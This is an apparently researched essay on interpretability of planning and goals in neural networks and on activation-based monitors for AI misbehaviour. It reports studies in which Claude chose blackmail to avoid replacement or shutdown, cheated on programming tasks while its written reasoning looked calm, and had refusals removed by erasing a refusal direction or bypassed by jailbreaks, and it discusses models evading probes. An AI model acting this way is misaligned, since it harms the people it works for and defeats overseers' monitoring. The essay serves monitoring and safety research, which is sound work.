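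In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found more backward planning. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they took the difference between its mean activations on lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token at the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the final word again. A line written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as a normal line led to its own. This test measures whether the wording alone suggests the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen instead kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a difference between the two wordings.

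In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found components that carry out the plan. They ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads the outputs they had under steering. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect on the next word. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they have much effect on the prediction only at certain points, usually late in the second line. A label such as "attends to the rhyme" would describe where these heads get their information but not when they affect the prediction.

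Smaller models may handle rhymes differently. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the position test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.457, but only when the feature was injected at the last token of the prompt. The rhyming word comes immediately after that token, so the intervention changed the choice of the next word, not a plan made several words ahead. Interventions at the line break had no effect. Six methods that don't use transcoders failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, which is hard to reconcile with Maar and colleagues' success in models of similar size. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

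### Looking ahead in chess

Plans are easier to study in games, because researchers can calculate the best moves and then look for them in the network. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It receives a position and gives a probability to every legal move, so any looking ahead has to happen inside the network.

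The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the right first move depends on the opponent's reply and the player's next move (the third move). A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the trained network stores information about the third move.

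Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by patching in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

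One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

These experiments show that the network represents part of a future line of play and uses it. Jenner and colleagues didn't recover the algorithm that produces this line, or test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

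The final layers can override a correct move found in earlier layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to the same network and collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. The winning moves were mostly checks and captures, often as part of a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

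In 63% of the puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so the last feed-forward layer must have lowered its rank. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was the cause. When they steered the network in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

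This override resembles the late suppression in language models. It also limits what a monitor could conclude from a stored plan. In these puzzles, a researcher who read the winning line from the middle layers and expected the network to play it would have been wrong every time. Sandmann and colleagues haven't explained how the late layers implement the preference for safety.

### The algorithm that forms a plan in Sokoban

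In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied agents built from a recurrent network, which updates its memory several times before each move. These agents learn by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For each square of the board, their probes read from the agent's memory the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

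The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The team could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by changing the representations of these directions.

Accurate arrows for the boxes are only part of a plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that the agent also has to know what order to move the boxes in and how to walk from one to the next.

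Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went furthest toward recovering the algorithm itself. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each a map with one value per square. In 59 of them, which the team called path channels, a high value means a box or the agent will later move from that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%.

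Editing the path channels also controlled the agent better than editing the directions found by probes. Edits to the box channels produced the intended action 86% of the time, compared with 83% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Because each channel has a fixed meaning, the team could read much of the algorithm from the weights:

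1. Connections from the input start short pieces of route next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Connections between neighboring squares extend each piece, forward from a box or backward from a target. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension. These values can also spread back along a route and erase a dead end.
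4. When two directions compete on the same square, each inhibits the other until only the stronger remains.

To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route soon suppressed the other. Removing the connections between the two directions kept both routes active. The researchers also strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

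The plan in this agent is therefore stored and active, and researchers can partly describe the process that selects it. The inhibition between directions is an action component because it switches off a competing route. A list of what each channel represents would include both routes but would not explain why one disappears. The account is partial because the team couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

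### A decision without its reasons

Chat models refuse some requests, and a refusal is a decision that researchers can locate without finding any plan. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues calculated the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. If $\hat r$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, they could erase it from an activation vector $x$:

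$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the direction at every layer and token made them mostly stop refusing, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. So the models store the variable, and it affects whether they refuse.

The second experiment also shows that the variable need not contain the reasons for a refusal, because a harmless instruction gives the model no reason to refuse. Suppose a request for a weapon and a request for someone's home address each add 3 to the refusal variable. A monitor that reads only this variable could predict a refusal in both cases but couldn't tell which request the model had received.

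Later work separates the judgment that a request is harmful from the decision to refuse it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

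Researchers have also questioned whether refusal has only one direction. *Minionese* cites a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that there are cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy are more similar to one another than to the directions for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

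Yet steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing harmless requests by mistake. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that this happens because the categories share a core of latents for refusing. Each category also has further latents that shape how the model words the refusal. A single direction therefore works well for changing whether a model refuses, but it leaves out differences between kinds of refusal, and erasing it can leave other refusal components in place.

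### Targets and goals

The simplest evidence that a network can represent an outcome comes from one trained to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network that track where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with those from another maze changed the network's behavior if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze. The network therefore stores several copies of the cheese's location, which influence where it goes.

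A stored location isn't a goal by itself. A network trained to avoid a cat would need to represent the cat's location just as clearly as one trained to reach it, and only their behavior would distinguish them. The maze network also had two goals, heading for the cheese in some mazes and the top-right corner in others. Someone who had found only the cheese channels would have missed the corner goal, which nobody had intended the network to learn.

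A goal might also exist only in the combined effect of many dispositions, as in Smith's argument about tacit representation. The Sokoban agent's preference for short routes is of this kind. The agent learned it because it lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner.

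For example, suppose one route is 4 squares long and another is 8, and each grows by one square per update from both ends. The short route is complete after 2 updates and may suppress the long one, which needs 4. Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A probe for route length in these channels would have found no stored value to explain the preference for shorter routes. The same agent has other channels that explicitly represent the targets, so one system can store a target and also have a preference that exists only in how it computes.

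Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal search. The claim depends on treating the values in the path channels as evaluations of possible moves. That is reasonable here because those values determine which route the agent keeps.

### From games to language model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied some of these tests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid written as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. A small neural network used as a probe could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations before the model reasoned about its move. Even on the largest grids, 15 by 15 squares, the probe's estimates of the agent's position and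 the goal were off by less than two squares on average. On 11 by 11 grids, the probe identified 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the imperfect decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor representation of the grid rather than from moving without a goal. But across all moves, the real grid explained the model's choices slightly better. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map, so the decoded map leaves out information that the model uses.

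They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, it predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time. Using activations recorded before reasoning, it was right about the first move only 42% of the time, but it did better on sequences of five or more moves. It predicted the first five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. Reasoning seems to shift the stored information from the longer route toward the next move.

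These results don't establish that the model acts on the information the probes decode. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes worked did not alter the model's choices. Patching had an effect only when it changed every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. The model stores the goal's location and the plan in a form that probes can decode, but their effect on its actions is much less certain than in the maze and Sokoban networks.

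The agent also seems to favor keys even when the task doesn't require them. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. If so, a probe for the stated goal would miss one influence on where the agent goes.

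The game studies are useful for research on language models mainly because of their methods. Probing for a plan, watching it form and then changing it is a sound procedure for any agent, and the chess network shows why the last step matters. The planning algorithm in the Sokoban network is weaker evidence about language models, because that network has one fixed task and a memory laid out like the board. A language model's task depends on its prompt, and the model may have no comparable map of its options. The planning that researchers have found in language models also varies by task. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry a planned rhyme contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question.

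The weak planning in these language models is also a poor guide to how well more capable ones plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improved with size. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model always continues from the correct text, even if its own earlier choice would have been wrong. Training in which a model continues from its own output, as many agents now do, might encourage more planning, but they didn't test this.

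## What monitoring goal-directed behavior needs from each kind of component

The probes for GPT-OSS-20B could partly predict the agent's next moves, but changing a single layer where they worked didn't alter its choices. This leaves a gap in any explanation of the agent's behavior, though the gap may matter less for monitoring. A monitor is a program that tracks a model as it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. It needs reliable signs of trouble but may not have to identify their causes.

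The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitors read only text, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to read activations as well: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor may find less in the text.

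Suppose an agent handles a company's email and could use what it reads to blackmail someone. A monitor should raise the alarm before the agent sends a threat. It has to distinguish an agent making a threat from one summarizing a news story about blackmail. It must rarely interrupt harmless work, and it has to keep working when a real case looks different from its training examples.

### Raising the alarm in time

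A probe can score every token as the model processes it, so it can raise an alarm partway through a task. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a probe for Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe detects both users who want help with cyberattacks and the model's steps in providing that help. It has about 350,000 parameters, reads the residual stream at one layer, and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens.

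The team divided long transcripts into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label the chunks as harmful or harmless. It then tested the probe at a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. In the 2,828 test transcripts that contained something harmful, the probe first raised an alarm during the first harmful chunk in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. It never raised an alarm in the other 6%. Even an alarm during the first harmful chunk can come too late, because one chunk may contain both the reasoning behind an action and the action itself.

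Some signals are present before the model has written anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed each direction by averaging the model's activations over stories about a character who feels the emotion, then subtracting the average across all the emotions. They don't claim that the model feels anything. Activity along these directions during a reply had a correlation of 0.87 with activity at the last token before the reply, and 0.59 with activity at the last token of the user's message. The test used only eight prompts and the first 20 tokens of each reply.

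An action component could show that the model has moved from considering an act to carrying it out. Many of the components that act directly on the output are in the last layers, but that doesn't make them too late for monitoring. A threatening email is hundreds of tokens long, and the model finishes its calculation for each token before it starts the next, so the timing of a warning depends on how early in the transcript the component becomes active.

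Monitoring stored plans might give the earliest warning, but later layers can override those plans, as in the chess network. Monitoring the final decision avoids this problem but leaves less time to respond.

### Discussing an act and doing it

A probe for deception must distinguish a lie from text about lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a simple probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They asked a model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted its activations on the answer "No" from those on "Yes". The probe scores each token of a response along the resulting direction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the opposite direction from what one would expect, based on their experimental results. The wording of the question was therefore not enough to establish what the direction measures.

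*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors fail on role-play and rely on accidental patterns in their training data. Role-play is naturally difficult for them because a model playing a dishonest character writes false statements without misleading the user who asked for them. Each probe's performance also varied greatly across kinds of test. To remove the accidental patterns, the study trains a new probe on elementary facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols.

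Better labels can teach a detector part of the distinction. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their probe on a label for each chunk of a transcript and another on a single label for the whole transcript. In one matched comparison, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.86 at finding the model's harmful steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the transcript-trained probe scored 0.62. The transcript-trained probe was slightly better at finding harmful transcripts, with 0.96 against 0.94. A detector can apparently recognize a conversation about cyberattacks without recognizing when the model starts to help.

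Their final probe still flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the team found that many of these chunks seemed to contain harmful material that the labels had missed.

An emotion direction can be active both when a model reads about something and when it acts. Anthropic's summary of the study (2026) describes a test in which Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The "desperate" direction became active when Claude read the executive's messages begging a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again when Claude reasoned about its own deadline and decided on blackmail.

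Steering showed that the "desperate" direction can influence the decision to blackmail. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Amplifying "desperate" raised the early version's rate, and amplifying "calm" lowered it. "Desperate" is therefore partly a feature detector and partly an action component, and its activation alone doesn't show whose desperation it represents.

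A month later, Goel and colleagues looked for features that would separate these cases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, they found several features related to desperation. Two that they compared closely were active on similar texts and promoted similar tokens. They then used the TWERA measure described earlier to examine the later features that each candidate affects. Only one candidate's connections suggested being desperate and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing desperation.

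Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. When the researchers amplified the feature connected to acting, the model blackmailed the executive to prevent its shutdown. Amplifying the other candidate features had no effect.

This is the most direct evidence that knowing a feature's effects could improve a monitor, but there is very little of it. Goel and colleagues describe one scenario and don't report how many features they tested, beyond "several", or how often the steered model chose blackmail. One success could be luck, especially since downstream connections only modestly improved the predictions in their ten other groups of features.

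Like other steering results, this one doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature. Researchers could test that in the early version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes chose blackmail without steering. They could take the runs that ended in blackmail, set the predicted features to zero, and count how many no longer ended that way.

### False alarms when bad behavior is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the behavior is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of transcripts that are bad, $r$ the detector's recall (the share of bad transcripts that it flags) and $f$ the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are actually bad, is

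$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 100 transcripts in a million are bad, and a detector flags 99% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. A second check examines only the flagged transcripts. Of these, it passes 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones to human reviewers.

| Stage | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
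| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| Passed by the second check | About 89 | About 500 | About 15% |

The second check reduces the number of transcripts reviewers must read from about 10,100 to about 590, but it misses ten more bad ones. It can be slow because it runs on only 1% of the traffic.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so the second is as accurate on flagged transcripts as on any others. But the same text might mislead both. If many of the detector's false alarms come from novelists writing blackmail scenes, the second check might send half of all the false alarms to the reviewers instead of 5%. That would be about 5,000 harmless transcripts, and the precision would drop to just under 2%.

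These error rates are invented, but real ones can be similar. At a stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.98% of harmless test transcripts and caught 80% of harmful ones. In the example, those rates would produce about 80 correct alarms and 9,800 false ones. The false alarm rate also depends on the traffic. At the looser setting, the probe flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment transcripts, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another data set.

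Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem at Google DeepMind when trying to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing a threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. Their findings, reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, informed the probes now used in Gemini.

They also tested a two-stage monitor in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty was large. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for the company's internal traffic, with activation probes first, then a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

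A second check could test the suspected feature's effect on a flagged email by setting the feature to zero and running the model again to see whether the threat disappears. This check's errors might be more independent of the detector's, since a novelist's blackmail scene could activate a feature that has no influence on what the agent does next. But as with any ablation, self-repair or a similar feature could compensate and hide the effect. Nobody has measured how often such a check would be right.

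### Situations missing from the training data

A detector learns from examples, and new situations can differ from those examples in ways as simple as length. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens. After training on short prompts, it missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long ones. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and the prompt's other 99,950 tokens each score −1. The average is −0.9975, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

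Taking the highest score instead of the average would find this request, but a long harmless prompt is also more likely to contain a high score. One probe that used maximum scores caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages the scores of ten neighboring tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. But it missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many when it read the text.

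Researchers at Google DeepMind had hoped that sparse autoencoders would help probes work in new situations. If latents match the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 by using probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, with requests from different data sets. They also included harmless tasks about harmful text, such as listing synonyms for the words in a dangerous request.

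A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect even on the new data, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The best single SAE latent couldn't reliably separate the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half of that gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lacked some information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on new data. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception.

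Researchers disagree about how much this result shows about SAEs. In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right ones. Another reader pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one the researchers used to label the data. A fairer test would be to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse. Goodfire has also argued that evaluations with clean labels and little difference between training and test data may underrate SAEs, though Smith and colleagues did test on new kinds of data.

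Dictionaries also helped find a flaw in the data. A latent that detected question marks was among the best at separating the two original data sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this difference and others before training their probes. The linear probe might otherwise have learned them, so its success partly depended on the SAE.

The audit described earlier, in which a team used SAE features to identify a model's hidden objective, is another example of this exploratory use. A probe for known kinds of harm would have been little help, because nobody had labeled examples of the objective. But Marks, who worked on the audit, notes that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, also worked well. Features can therefore lead investigators to a hidden objective, but the audit doesn't show that they are necessary for finding one.

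Sometimes more examples may not help. Marks imagines two mechanisms, one that outputs what the model represents as true and one that outputs what people already think is true. If the two give the same answer in every example that researchers can label, no classifier trained on those labels can reliably distinguish them. Researchers would have to find out which mechanism produces the answer, and Marks sees this as one of the main reasons to study models' internals. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put enough effort into creating better data.

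Knowing a component's effects could also help a monitor cover situations nobody has listed. Amplifying the "desperate" direction made Claude more likely to blackmail and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Anthropic suggests that a general signal like this might work better as an early warning than a list of specific bad behaviors.

### When a detector is enough

The best argument for using detectors alone is that they already work fairly well and require little computation. Kramár and colleagues' best probes had error rates similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano and colleagues' monitor, which ran its probe on an extra processor, reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% when 64 people used Beam at once. Rerunning every transcript with some features removed would at least double the computation.

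Their probe also caught attacks that had got past Beam's other safeguards. When the team replayed successful attacks from an automated attacker, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested, at least one attack still got through. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

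A monitor doesn't need a direction that causes the behavior. In all seven models tested in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along the direction of a probe for factual errors failed to correct them. The probe could still flag a likely error before the model wrote its first word. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier, but that may not matter to someone who only has to decide which transcripts to review.

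Activations can also contain warning signs that the text lacks. In the programming tasks, the "desperate" direction grew more active after each failed attempt and peaked when Claude considered cheating. Amplifying it sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

Knowing the cause matters more after the alarm, when developers have to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. Lindsey says the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to break models down completely into understandable parts. The team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including both monitors that read activations and investigations into the causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December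 2025. These decisions show what the two teams consider most useful now, but they don't establish that a fuller account of a model is impossible.

### Suppressed concepts and tacit goals

Detectors are less reliable when the danger depends on how components interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an active blackmail concept raises the score of a threatening reply by 3, while another component lowers it by 4. The net effect is −1, and the agent stays polite. In an unfamiliar situation, the second component might lower the score by only 1, for a net effect of +2. The concept is equally active in both cases, so a detector for it can't distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one.

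A monitor that also read the suppressing component could tell these cases apart. Models do contain components of this general kind, such as the suppression neurons in the late layers, but the known ones act on groups of tokens and not on behaviors such as blackmail. In a closer example from the emotion experiments, reducing activity along the "nervous" direction made the early version of Sonnet 4.5 more likely to choose blackmail. A monitor that looks for active concepts would miss this warning sign, because the sign is low activity.

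Effects don't always grow with amplification either. Moderate amplification of the "angry" direction increased blackmail, but stronger amplification made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as a threat. Someone who knew only that anger increases blackmail would have predicted the wrong behavior under strong amplification.

A feature detector could miss a tacit goal because the model may not represent it. The Sokoban agent, for example, prefers short routes without recording their length. Similarly, a language model agent might gradually gain access to more of a company's systems through habits that are each reasonable alone. A list of action components might not reveal this tendency either, because it would come from how the components work together over many steps. The individual steps would still be visible in the agent's actions, so a monitor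 that tracked the agent's total access could detect the result without finding a goal inside the model.

Most large tests of deployed probes concern people who misuse a model and can't directly control its activations. The results might not apply to a model with its own reasons to avoid detection. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model that deliberately tried to evade it, and they consider the question especially important if developers use the probe's scores in training. Such training could reward the model for changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the behavior, even though the behavior continues.
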